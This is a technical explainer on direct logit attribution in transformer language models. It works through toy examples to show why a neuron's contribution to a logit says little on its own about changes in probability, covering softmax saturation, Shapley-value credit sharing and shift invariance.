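# Why a single neuron's contribution to the logits is hard to read on its own

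## How does one neuron's output become part of a token's score?

Direct logit attribution is a method from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. It splits the score a language model gives a possible next word into shares, one for each internal component. A researcher can use it to find how much one neuron, out of tens of thousands, added to the score of "tea" on a particular prompt. Calculating a share takes little compute, and the shares add up to the whole score. But people usually want to know whether the neuron made the word more likely, and by how much, and its share of the score doesn't show that on its own.

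### The parts

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and much of the early work used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a prompt, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1.

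Most language models today are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer in terms of its residual stream, a vector at each position in the text that is updated layer by layer. The vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token. Each layer then adds the outputs of two blocks to the vector. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP block (multilayer perceptron, often called the feed-forward network) further processes the position's own vector.

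A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block. It has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights, each as long as the residual stream. The model multiplies the stream by the input weights and passes the result through a non-linear function to get a single number, the neuron's activation. It then scales the output weights by that activation and adds them to the stream. The output weights don't change after training, so a neuron always pushes the stream along the same line, and the prompt affects only how far. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or about 36,000 in total (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*).

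After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the stream. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square instead. The model then applies the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector per token. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the normalised stream, calculated by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results.

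### The sum

Since every block only ever adds to the stream, the final residual stream at the last position of the prompt is itself a sum. Write aᵢ for the activation of neuron i and wᵢ for its output weights:

x = embedding + attention outputs + Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ

The sum over i covers every neuron in every layer, at the last position only. The same neurons also fire at earlier positions, but their output there can reach the prediction only if an attention block moves it to the last position, where it counts as part of an attention output. Models with bias vectors also have a few constant terms.

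If the model applied the unembedding directly to x, the derivation would end here, because the dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the dot products. But the model normalises x first. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that only one of LayerNorm's four steps is an obstacle. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gains are both linear, so one can multiply them into the unembedding ahead of time. The learned bias gives each token a constant that no component influences. The obstacle is the division by the standard deviation, a single number for the whole vector that differs from prompt to prompt and depends on everything in the stream.

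Call this number s, the scale. Ferrando and colleagues report the same result in the form in which people use it: LayerNorm is a linear map plus a constant, provided that one treats the standard deviation as a constant too. So run the model on the prompt, record the s that it computed, and hold it there. Let uₜ be the unembedding vector of token t with the gains and the mean subtraction already multiplied in, and let bₜ be the token's constant. Then

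logit of t = [ embedding · uₜ + attention outputs · uₜ + Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢ · uₜ) ] / s + bₜ

Every component now has a term of its own. The term that belongs to neuron i is its logit contribution to token t:

cᵢ(t) = aᵢ × (wᵢ · uₜ) / s

A neuron's contribution to a token's score is how strongly the neuron fired, times how well its output weights line up with the token's vector, divided by the scale of the whole residual stream.

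### A worked example

This example uses a toy model with a three-dimensional residual stream and a three-token vocabulary of "tea", "coffee" and "milk". The model uses RMSNorm with every gain equal to 1 and has no biases. The unembedding vectors are (2, −1, 0) for "tea", (1, 0, 1) for "coffee" and (0, 2, 1) for "milk".

On some prompt the embedding is (1, 1, 0) and the attention outputs sum to (2, 1, 0.5). Neuron A has output weights (1, −1, 0) and an activation of 1.5, so it adds (1.5, −1.5, 0). Neuron B has output weights (1, 1, 1) and an activation of 0.5, so it adds (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The four vectors sum to (5, 1, 1). The squares of the sum's entries are 25, 1 and 1. Their mean is 9, so the scale s is √9 = 3.

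The dot product of neuron A's output weights with the vector for "tea" is 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) + 0 × 0 = 3. Multiply by the activation of 1.5, divide by 3, and neuron A has added 1.5 to the logit of "tea". The same steps for every component and every token give this table, with entries rounded to two places:

| | tea | coffee | milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Attention outputs | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
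| Neuron A | 1.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Neuron B | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Logit | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

We can check the bottom row without the decomposition. The normalised stream is (5, 1, 1) divided by 3, and its dot product with (2, −1, 0) is 9/3 = 3. The softmax turns the three logits into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Neuron A supplied half of the logit of "tea", more than any other component. This doesn't establish that it supplied half of the probability, or even that "tea" leads because of neuron A. The table can't support the claim about probability because none of its rows use the softmax.

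### Logit weights and logit contributions

Two different numbers are called a neuron's "effect on the logits", and papers do not always make clear which one they use. The logit weight is the dot product wᵢ · uₜ on its own. It depends only on the model's weights, so one can compute it without running the model. For neuron A, the logit weights are 3 for "tea", 1 for "coffee" and −2 for "milk" on every prompt. The logit contribution is the amount the neuron adds to a token's logit on one prompt, and it also depends on the activation and the scale. On a prompt where neuron A has an activation of 0.3 and the scale is 6, it adds 0.15 to "tea", a tenth of what it added above.

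Geva and colleagues make the same distinction in different terms. They call the dot product of the output weights with a token's vector the static score, because it does not depend on the input, and they call the activation the dynamic coefficient. The product of the two is the neuron's effective score for that token. Their derivation leaves out LayerNorm, so the effective score is the logit contribution before the division by s. They report in an appendix that their findings hold with LayerNorm applied.

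When a paper describes a neuron by a list of its top tokens, the list normally comes from the logit weights. Geva and colleagues tested how well people could interpret such lists. They sampled ten neurons from each layer of the 12-layer GPT-2, took the 30 tokens with the highest logit weights for each, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns shared by at least four tokens. One neuron had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. Overall, the students connected 37% of the top tokens to some concept, against 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. On a second model, a 16-layer one trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55% and 23%. The lists therefore carry some information about what a neuron is for, although in GPT-2 the students found no pattern for most of the tokens. Geva and colleagues think these figures are too low because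 the students saw the tokens without context, and many were fragments of words.

A list of a neuron's top tokens does not show whether the neuron ever fires. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) measured neuron activations in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons stayed at exactly zero on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Each of these neurons has output weights, and therefore a logit weight for every token in the vocabulary, so one could list its top 30 tokens even though it contributed zero to the logits on all of that text.

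A neuron's contribution can also have the opposite sign to its logit weight, because some activation functions can go negative. OPT's never does, so a positive logit weight there never produces a negative contribution. GPT-2's dips slightly below zero. In the gated MLPs of many recent open models, the activation is a product of two numbers and can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron lowers the scores of the tokens at the top of its list. The bottom of the list matters even when the activation is positive. Voita and colleagues found thousands of neurons that fire on one particular token or a few variants of it. For over 80% of them, the output weights pointed away from that token, so the neuron lowers the score of the token that has just occurred while raising candidates for the next one. Earlier work had read only the top of the lists and had not reported this.

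Geva and colleagues measured the size of these contributions in a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They looked at cases where an MLP block moved the model's eventual prediction into first place and it stayed there through the last layer. In each such block, they took the ten neurons that had added the longest vectors to the stream. The effective scores of these neurons for the winning token averaged 1.3 and ranged from −4.9 to 8.5, while ten neurons picked at random scored between −0.2 and 0.2. These scores have not been divided by s, so they are not directly comparable to the model's actual logits. They do show that a few neurons in a layer add large terms of either sign to the sum, while the typical neuron adds almost nothing.

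### Where the practice came from

The first widely used tool of this kind was the logit lens, which appeared in 2020. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if the model had stopped there, and shows which tokens would have scored highest. On GPT-2, these tokens often made sense well before the last layer. The logit lens decodes everything added to the stream up to that layer together, so it doesn't show which component added what.

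In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic presented an approach closely related to the logit lens, but they studied the separate parts of the stream. They argued that because the stream is only a sum of what attention heads (the separate units of an attention block) and neurons have written, it is natural to multiply out each part and see how it connects to the logits. Most of their paper concerns small models that have attention blocks and no MLPs. A short passage near the end notes that multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding shows how its activation affects the logits, and that this is a simple linear function. They also warned that the approach gets harder in deeper networks, where one MLP block affects the next, and admitted that they had made much less progress on neurons than on attention. Until then this kind of analysis had worked mainly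 for attention heads, and in March 2022 a study by Geva and colleagues made it work for MLP blocks.

The name "direct logit attribution" came somewhat later than the idea. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, explains the "direct" with one line of algebra. Let a be the output of some component (an attention head in his note, but a neuron works the same way), and let R(a) be everything that later blocks compute once a is in the stream. The logits are then the unembedding applied to a, plus the unembedding applied to R(a). The first term is the direct effect, the only one that a logit contribution measures. The second is the indirect effect, which can be larger than the direct effect or have the opposite sign.

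### What is exact

In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) propose a method for editing the facts that a model has stored, which requires finding the neurons that matter for a given fact. In an appendix, they state the decomposition as a theorem and prove that the contribution of any single MLP neuron to a token's logit is "strictly additive and independent of other neurons". They write the MLP output as a sum over neurons, substitute that into the sum for the residual stream, and then substitute the stream into the formula for the logit. The result is a base logit, made up of the embedding and the attention outputs, plus one term per neuron.

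The algebra is correct, but the theorem covers less than its wording suggests. Its proof starts from a lemma that defines the logit as the dot product of the final residual stream with the token's vector, without normalising the stream first. GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, the models Yang and colleagues use in their experiments, both normalise the stream before the unembedding, so the theorem doesn't describe them exactly. If we hold the scale s at its value from the actual run and divide every term by it, the contributions add up again, but only for that value of s. In the toy example, removing neuron A's vector changes s from 3 to 2.55, so the logit of "tea" becomes 1.77 rather than the 1.50 expected from the table.

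The word "independent" is more misleading. The theorem treats all activations as fixed, as they are in a finished run. But Yang and colleagues write the logit for any set of active neurons as the base logit plus those neurons' terms, and conclude that neurons do not interact in the logits. For most of the network, this formula would poorly predict the effect of switching other neurons off, though a reader could easily take it as such a prediction. A neuron in layer 5 changes the stream from which every neuron in layer 6 computes its activation, so removing it also changes the terms of later neurons. The base logit changes too, because it includes the outputs of later attention blocks, which read the same stream. The problem disappears only in the last MLP block, because only the normalisation and the unembedding come after it.

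For one run of the model on one prompt, with the activations and the scale as they were in that run, the terms add up to the logit exactly, apart from rounding. This holds for a model of any size. If a correctly working tool reports that a neuron added 1.5 to the logit of "tea", then the neuron did add 1.5, but it is still hard to tell from that number what the neuron did to the prediction.

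## Why can a large addition to a logit leave the probability almost unchanged?

Suppose that a neuron adds an amount c to the logit of one token and nothing to any other logit. Real neurons add something to nearly every token's logit, which the next section covers, but the one-token case already explains much of the gap between logits and probabilities. Many services that run language models let users make the same kind of addition through a control called logit bias, which adds a fixed number to a token's logit just before the softmax. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, learned one such number for every token in the vocabulary. The adapted model beat the base model on mathematical and reasoning benchmarks with no change to its weights.

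### From logits to odds

Let z be the token's logit without the neuron, and let Z be the softmax denominator without the neuron, the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The token's baseline probability is then p = e^z / Z. Adding c to the logit multiplies the token's exponential by e^c. The numerator becomes e^z · e^c. The denominator becomes Z − e^z + e^z · e^c, because the terms of the other tokens stay as they were. Divide both by Z, and the new probability is

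p′ = p·e^c / (1 − p + p·e^c)

The baseline probability is on the right-hand side, so nobody can get from c to p′ without also knowing p.

We can try this on the toy model, where neuron A added 1.5 to the logit of "tea". Take that 1.5 away, leave "coffee" at 2 and "milk" at 1, and "tea" has a baseline probability of 0.31. Put p = 0.31 and c = 1.5 into the formula and it returns 0.67, the probability that the toy model actually gave. (Neuron A also changed the logits of "coffee" and "milk", and this calculation leaves those changes in place.)

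The formula gets much simpler in terms of odds. The odds of a token are p / (1 − p), its probability divided by the probability of everything else. Adding c changes them to

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^c × p / (1 − p)

Adding c to a logit multiplies the odds by e^c, so the log-odds rise by exactly c, whatever the baseline was. The logit contribution therefore fully describes the change in log-odds, but few people have any intuition for that scale. Statisticians call the factor e^c an odds ratio. Norton, Wang and Ai (2004), in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, describe it as "the ratio of ratios" and doubt that people understand it. They note that it is close to the ratio of probabilities when the probabilities are small, and that researchers often read it that way even when they are not small.

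Here is what a contribution of 5 does from five different baselines. Since e^5 is about 148, the odds grow 148-fold in every row.

| Baseline probability | Probability with the neuron | Increase | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 148 |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 129 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99993 | 0.0099 | 1.01 |

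The logit contribution is the same in every row, but the probability increases about 4,000 times as much in the third row as in the first.

### The two flat ends

In the top row, the exponential of the token's logit is a millionth of the denominator, and it is still a tiny part after the neuron multiplies it by 148. To raise a token's probability from p to one half, a neuron has to add log((1 − p)/p) to its logit. That is 4.6 for a token at 0.01, 6.9 for one at 0.001 and 13.8 for one at a millionth. If GPT-2 spread its probability evenly over its 50,257 tokens, each would need 10.8.

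The bottom row is flat for a different reason. A token with probability 0.99 already accounts for nearly all of the denominator, so when the neuron multiplies the numerator by 148, the denominator grows almost as much and the probability hardly changes. It could rise by at most 0.01. People call this softmax saturation.

For a very small c, the probability changes by about p(1 − p) times c, since p(1 − p) is the slope of the formula at c = 0. The slope is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It is 0.0099 at both 0.01 and 0.99, and about a millionth at 0.000001. At p = 0.5, a contribution of 0.1 therefore raises the probability by about 0.025. The approximation fails for c = 5 because a contribution that large can move the probability far enough to change the slope substantially. It predicts an increase of 0.05 for the token at 0.01, which actually gains 0.59, and an impossible increase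 of 1.25 for the token at 0.5. The token that gains most from a contribution of 5 starts at 0.076 and ends at 0.924, passing through the range where the slope is greatest.

An addition of 5 to the logit barely changes a probability near 0 or near 1, but it changes the log-probability much more near 0. The token that went from 0.000001 to 0.00015 gained almost the full 5 nats. A model's loss on a token is minus the log of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the neuron lowers the loss by nearly 5 nats whenever this rare token comes next. The token that went from 0.99 to 0.99993 gained only 0.01 nats, but even that can matter over a long text. If a model gives each of 100 correct tokens a probability of 0.99, it has a 37% chance of sampling all of them, and at 0.99993 it has a 99% chance. Whether a small change in a single token's probability is negligible therefore depends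 on what one wants to know.

### Doubling the activation

A neuron's logit contribution c is proportional to its activation, as long as the scale s stays fixed. If the activation doubles, the contribution doubles too, but the factor on the token's odds is squared, going from e^c to e^(2c). For example, a neuron that multiplied a token's odds by 148 multiplies them by about 22,000 when its activation doubles.

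By the same rule, a weak activation has less effect than its size suggests. If a neuron at its strongest activation multiplies the odds of a token by 1,000, then at a tenth of that activation it multiplies them by about 2. Someone who studies the neuron only on prompts where it activates strongly will overestimate its effect on other prompts.

The probability first grows faster than the activation and then stops growing. The next table follows the token with a baseline of 0.000001 as the neuron fires more and more strongly:

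| Activation (multiples of the original) | Logit contribution | Probability of the token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.00015 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.99999 |

Three of the five equal steps barely change the probability, and the step from 2 to 3 accounts for about three quarters of its final value. Plotted, the probability follows an S-shaped curve.

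Steering experiments find the same S-curve. To steer a model, a researcher adds a chosen vector, multiplied by an adjustable strength, to the residual stream. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model in which the logits are a linear function of the stream. They proved that the total probability of the target concept's tokens rises along an S-curve as the strength increases. The probabilities of most of the individual tokens rise and then fall, because a few other tokens gain more from the same vector. Tests on eleven language models confirmed their predictions. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled steering as an addition to the log-odds of a behaviour. Their predictions for held-out strengths correlated at 0.98 with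 the probabilities they measured in Llama-3.1-8B. Both groups steered real models at middle layers, so their vectors also passed through later layers before reaching the logits. The S-curve is therefore an empirical finding in those models, whereas for a direct contribution to one logit it follows from the softmax alone.

### The effect on the whole distribution

When one token's probability rises, the total probability of the others falls. To measure the change in the whole distribution with one number, researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each token, they take the natural log of its probability with the neuron divided by its probability without it. They then average these logs over all tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities with the neuron. The result is in nats.

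In the one-token case we can calculate this exactly by starting from the finished run and taking the contribution away. The token's share of the softmax denominator in that run is p′. Removing c shrinks this share by a factor of e^(−c), so the denominator as a whole is multiplied by 1 − p′(1 − e^(−c)). The log of the denominator therefore changes by

log(1 − p′(1 − e^(−c)))

For a positive c this is a negative number. Every other token's log-probability goes up by that amount, because its numerator is the same and its denominator is smaller. The token itself loses c from its logit and gets the same amount back from the denominator. The weighted average comes to

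KL divergence = p′c + log(1 − p′(1 − e^(−c)))

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, derive the expression for the denominator and use it to calculate how much removing a single weight changes the loss, in an experiment that a later section describes. They also use an approximation to the KL divergence that is cheaper to average over a large body of text:

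KL divergence ≈ ½ p′(1 − p′) c²

The factor p′(1 − p′) is the slope again, this time at the probability the token has in the finished run. For small contributions the approximation is good. With p′ = 0.5 and c = 1 it gives 0.125 nats, and the exact figure is 0.120. For contributions between −0.2 and 0.2, the approximation is within 7% of the exact figure at any probability. The neurons people write about tend to have much larger contributions. Here are both figures for the five tokens in the earlier table, each with a contribution of 5:

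| Baseline probability | Probability with the neuron | Exact (nats) | Approximation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00015 | 0.00059 | 0.0019 |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.65 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.99993 | 0.0096 | 0.00085 |

The approximation is three times too high in the top row and eleven times too low in the bottom row. It also ranks the effect on the token that started at 0.001 far above the effect on the token that started at 0.5, though the effect on the second token is actually somewhat larger.

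At high probabilities, the approximation is wrong because it uses only the slope at the token's starting probability. The curve is nearly flat at 0.993, but removing a contribution of 5 lowers the probability to 0.5, across a much steeper part of the curve. The error at low probabilities comes from squaring c. For a rare token and a large c, the approximation grows with c², while the exact divergence grows roughly in proportion to c.

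### Two neurons and one token

So far we have considered the effect of one neuron against a baseline produced by the rest of the model. That baseline includes the contributions of other neurons that raise the same token's logit.

Take a token with a probability of 0.0001 and two neurons, C and D, that each add 5 to its logit. Add C's contribution and the probability goes to 0.015. Then add D's and it goes to 0.69. It looks as if C contributed 0.015 and D contributed 0.67. Add them in the other order, though, and the two figures change places. The neurons made identical contributions to the logit, and all that separates them is which one we happened to count first. The model itself has no such order, because the softmax receives only the total. (Even if C is in an earlier layer than D, nothing turns into a probability until both have been added.)

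Removing each neuron in turn from the finished run and measuring the drop in probability does not avoid the question, because the drops add up to about twice the increase we were trying to divide. Without C, the probability falls from 0.69 to 0.015, a drop of 0.67. Removing D instead causes the same drop, so the total is 1.35.

At the other end of the curve, removing a neuron understates its effect instead of overstating it. Suppose the token had started at a probability of 0.5. With both C and D it reaches 0.99995, and with either one alone it reaches 0.993, so removing just one lowers the probability by less than 0.007. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they raised the probability from 0.5 to nearly 1.

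Game theory has a standard method for dividing up a joint result, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. List every order in which the players could join the game. In each order, record how much the result changes when a given player joins, and average these changes over all the orders. *NeuroGame Transformer* (2026), which applies the method to the tokens of a text, writes it as

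φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [ v(players before i, and i) − v(players before i) ]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n players, and v is the value that a group of players achieves. With v as the token's probability, C and D each get the average of 0.015 and 0.67, which is 0.34. This solves part of the problem, because nobody has to choose an order, neurons with equal contributions get equal shares, and the shares add up to the whole increase.

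A neuron's share still depends on which other neurons are present. C raises the probability by 0.015 on its own, but its share is 0.34 when D is present, even though C itself hasn't changed. The shares also aren't proportional to the logit contributions when these are unequal. If C adds 2 to the logit and D adds 8, the probability still ends at 0.69, but C's share is 0.23, a third of the increase, although C supplies only a fifth of the addition to the logit. And because a share is an average over orders, it needn't match any effect one could observe. In the original case, adding C to a model without D raises the probability by 0.015, and removing C from the full model lowers it by 0.67, so neither experiment gives C's share of 0.34.

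Averaging cannot determine which v to use, so someone has to choose it first. *TokenShapley* (2025) defines a Shapley value only relative to a chosen "utility function", such as a model's accuracy. If v is the log-odds, C and D get 5 each in either order, so averaging is unnecessary. If v is the log-probability, whichever neuron comes first adds 4.99 and the other adds 3.85, so each gets 4.42. Two neurons that contribute 2 and 8 get 20% and 80% of the credit if v is the log-odds, but 33% and 67% if v is the probability. *The Problem with Interactions* (Grossmann, 2025) makes the same point about treatments in an experiment. Suppose 60% of people succeed with no treatment, 80% with one treatment and 30% with another. If the two treatments do not interact, the expected success rate for people who get both is 50% if the effects add in probability, 40% if they multiply the probability, and 53%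 if they add in log-odds.

The amount of computation is also a problem, because two neurons have two orders but ten have more than three million. In practice people sample some of the orders, as *NeuroGame Transformer* does. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) treats the units of a trained network as the players and measures how well the network performs when different sets of units are missing. That measurement is broader than the one here because it includes the units' effect on later units, whereas C and D have fixed contributions.

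Social scientists face the same difficulty with logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes-or-no outcome by adding up terms on the log-odds scale, so that a coefficient plays the part of c. Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, explains that a coefficient has the same effect on the log-odds everywhere, while its effect on the probability depends on the other variables. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, showed that the interaction between two variables, measured in probability, can even have the opposite sign to the coefficient that researchers were reading it from. They found 72 articles in 13 economics journals that used such coefficients, and none interpreted them correctly. Even when the interaction's coefficient is zero, a formula from Norton and colleagues gives an interaction in probability equal to the product of the two variables'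 coefficients and p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). For two positive coefficients, this is positive below a probability of one half and negative above it. That is why D gained more than C when the token started at 0.0001 and would have gained less if it had started at 0.5. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, calls such interactions mechanical, because they come from the shape of the curve and not from any influence of one variable on the other. He recommends that researchers choose the scale to suit the question. If they want to know whether texting parents makes a student more likely to get an A, the ceiling is real and they should use the probability. If grades only stand in for how involved the student is, they should use the coefficient. Mood's main warning is that a coefficient estimated from data also absorbs the effect of variables the researcher left out. This doesn't apply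 to neurons, because a logit contribution is calculated from the model's own weights and activations rather than estimated.

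## Why must a contribution be compared with what the neuron adds to other tokens?

A real neuron changes practically all the logits at once, not just one as in the calculations so far. A token whose logit rises can therefore still lose probability if the logits of other tokens rise more.

### The zero point

Suppose a neuron adds the same amount k to every logit. This multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of each softmax probability by e^k, so the factor cancels and no probability changes, whether k is 0.1 or 100. This property is called shift invariance.

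A lemma in *AutoTool* (2025) proves that adding the same constant to every logit is the only change that leaves every probability the same. If two sets of logits give the same probabilities, the ratio of a token's two exponentials must equal the ratio of the two softmax denominators. That ratio is the same for every token, so its log is the constant by which all the logits differ. A model's probabilities therefore determine the difference between any two logits, but not their overall level.

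For example, suppose we add the vector (−2, 1, 0) to all three unembedding vectors in the earlier toy model and change nothing else. The logits of "tea", "coffee" and "milk" drop from 3, 2 and 1 to 0, −1 and −2, but the probabilities are still 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The size of the drop varies between prompts, but it is always the same for all three tokens, so the new model makes the same predictions as the old one on every prompt. Neuron A's contributions to the three logits, however, change from 1.5, 0.5 and −1 to 0, −1 and −2.5. It supplies half of the "tea" logit in the old model and none of it in the new one, but in both models it adds 1 more to "tea" than to "coffee" and 2.5 more to "tea" than to "milk".

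Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, used shift invariance to criticise a common way of explaining image classifiers. The method takes the gradient of one class's logit with respect to the pixels (how fast the logit would change if each pixel changed slightly) and treats the pixels with the largest gradients as the important ones. Srinivas and Fleuret add an arbitrary function of the image, g, to every logit. For any one image, this adds the same number to each logit, so the probabilities, the loss and the gradients of the loss stay the same. But the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of g, and since g can be any function, the explanation can be made arbitrary. They conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

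*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a working image classifier that was altered by adding the same amount to every logit. The amount was ten times the sum of the activations at one corner of the network's last pooling layer. This changed the explanations computed from logits but not the heatmaps computed from probabilities.

"Meaningless" is a little strong for a trained network, which has definite logits that nobody has altered. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of ordinary classifiers look so sensible if they could have been anything. They suggest that the logits also encode how typical an image is of its class, and when they trained networks in a way that strengthened this property, the gradients became more informative. So the overall level of the logits may well reflect something about the input. But it doesn't affect which token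 the model prefers, which is normally what someone wants to know when they look up a neuron's contribution to "tea".

*Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out that shift invariance fails in models that apply a non-linear function to the logits before the softmax. One example is tanh soft-capping, which replaces each logit z with s·tanh(z/s) and so keeps it between −s and s. With a cap of 30, logits of 10 and 5 come out 4.7 apart. With 20 added to both, they come out only 2.4 apart, because the cap compresses large logits more than small ones. In such a model, a neuron that adds the same amount to every logit does change the probabilities. Dividing all logits by a temperature, or adding a fixed bias to each, preserves shift invariance.

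### Which tokens gain

Write cₜ for the neuron's contribution to token t, and pₜ for the token's baseline probability. Every token's exponential now gets a factor of its own, so the softmax denominator grows by a factor of Σᵥ pᵥ·e^(cᵥ), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Divide token t's factor, e^(cₜ), by this one and take logs:

change in log pₜ = cₜ − log Σᵥ pᵥ·e^(cᵥ)

This is exact for contributions of any size, as long as the scale s stays fixed. The sum is the average of the factors e^(cᵥ), weighted by each token's baseline probability. A token becomes more likely if its factor is above this average and less likely if it is below. The log of the average is the same for every token, so we call it the shared term. If the neuron added an extra k to every logit, the shared term would also grow by k, and the k would cancel.

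Suppose the other components give tokens A, B and C logits of 2, 2 and 0, so their baseline probabilities are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. A neuron then adds 3 to A, 4 to B and 0 to C. This multiplies A's exponential by 20 and B's by 55 and leaves C's unchanged. The average of these factors, weighted by the baseline probabilities, is 35. Since A's factor is below this average, its probability falls from 0.47 to 0.27, even though the neuron added 3 to its logit. If C had been the only competitor, the same 3 would have raised A's probability from 0.88 to 0.99.

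For small contributions the formula becomes simpler, because the shared term is then close to the probability-weighted mean contribution:

change in log pₜ ≈ cₜ − Σᵥ pᵥcᵥ

Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same expression as a gradient in *Distillation as Probability Transport*. The gradient of a token's log-probability is 1 minus its probability with respect to its own logit, and the negative of each other token's probability with respect to that token's logit. They study a training method in which a small model learns from a larger one by receiving credit for one token at a time, and they object that such credit doesn't specify where the probability comes from or goes to.

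### Which mean to subtract

The obvious remedy for an arbitrary zero point is to subtract some average of all the contributions from each one. DeepLIFT, a method that explains a neural network's outputs by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, did this early on. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) observed that a neuron with equal weights to all classes has no effect after the softmax, so they subtracted the mean over the classes from each weight to make such a neuron contribute zero. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) subtract the mean from the contributions instead of the weights and justify this by shift invariance.

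Shift invariance is a good reason to subtract something, but it doesn't single out the plain mean. Any average whose weights add up to 1 rises by k when all contributions rise by k, so subtracting any of them removes the arbitrary constant. The choice matters a great deal on the example:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Probability with the neuron | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.002 |
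| Contribution | +3 | +4 | 0 |
| Contribution minus plain mean | +0.67 | +1.67 | −2.33 |
| Contribution minus probability-weighted mean | −0.28 | +0.72 | −3.28 |
| Exact change in log-probability | −0.56 | +0.44 | −3.56 |

Subtracting the plain mean, 2.33, leaves A at +0.67, which wrongly suggests that the neuron promoted A. Subtracting the probability-weighted mean, 3.28, leaves A at −0.28, which has the right sign but is only half of the true change. The plain mean goes wrong because it gives C as much weight as B, although C has little probability to lose and B is the only serious alternative to A.

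The problem gets much worse with a real vocabulary, because nearly all tokens are implausible on most prompts. If we add 997 tokens to the example, each with a logit of −10 and a contribution of zero, their combined probability is 0.003, and A's probability still falls from 0.47 to 0.27. But the plain mean drops from 2.33 to 0.007, so subtracting it leaves A's contribution almost unchanged at +2.99. The weighted mean hardly changes, and subtracting it gives A a contribution of −0.27.

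Implausible tokens can also make a contribution look large when it barely changes the probabilities. Suppose that "tea" and "coffee" each have a baseline probability of 0.495, and the other 50,255 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary share the last 0.01. A neuron adds 1 to the logits of "tea" and "coffee" and subtracts 1 from all the others. The plain mean is almost −1, so "tea" and "coffee" each score about +2 relative to it. But the probability of "tea" only rises from 0.495 to 0.499, because the other tokens had only 0.01 of probability to lose.

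Some studies still subtract the plain mean. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a study of how models compensate for missing components, shifts the logits at every position to average zero, which is enough to keep shifts common to all tokens from looking like compensation. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, subtract the average unembedding vector from the target token's vector, which is equivalent. They say that this centred score measures how much a component raises the token's probability, rather than its raw logit, but token A is a counterexample. The plain and weighted means are equal only if the contributions are uncorrelated with the baseline probabilities across the vocabulary, as when all tokens are equally likely.

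The plain mean still has practical advantages. It needs no baseline probabilities, so one can subtract it from a neuron's logit weights once, without running the model. It also works for people who cannot see the logits. Companies that sell access to a model often return only log-probabilities, and *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) notes that subtracting the mean log-probability from these gives the same vector as subtracting the mean logit from the logits.

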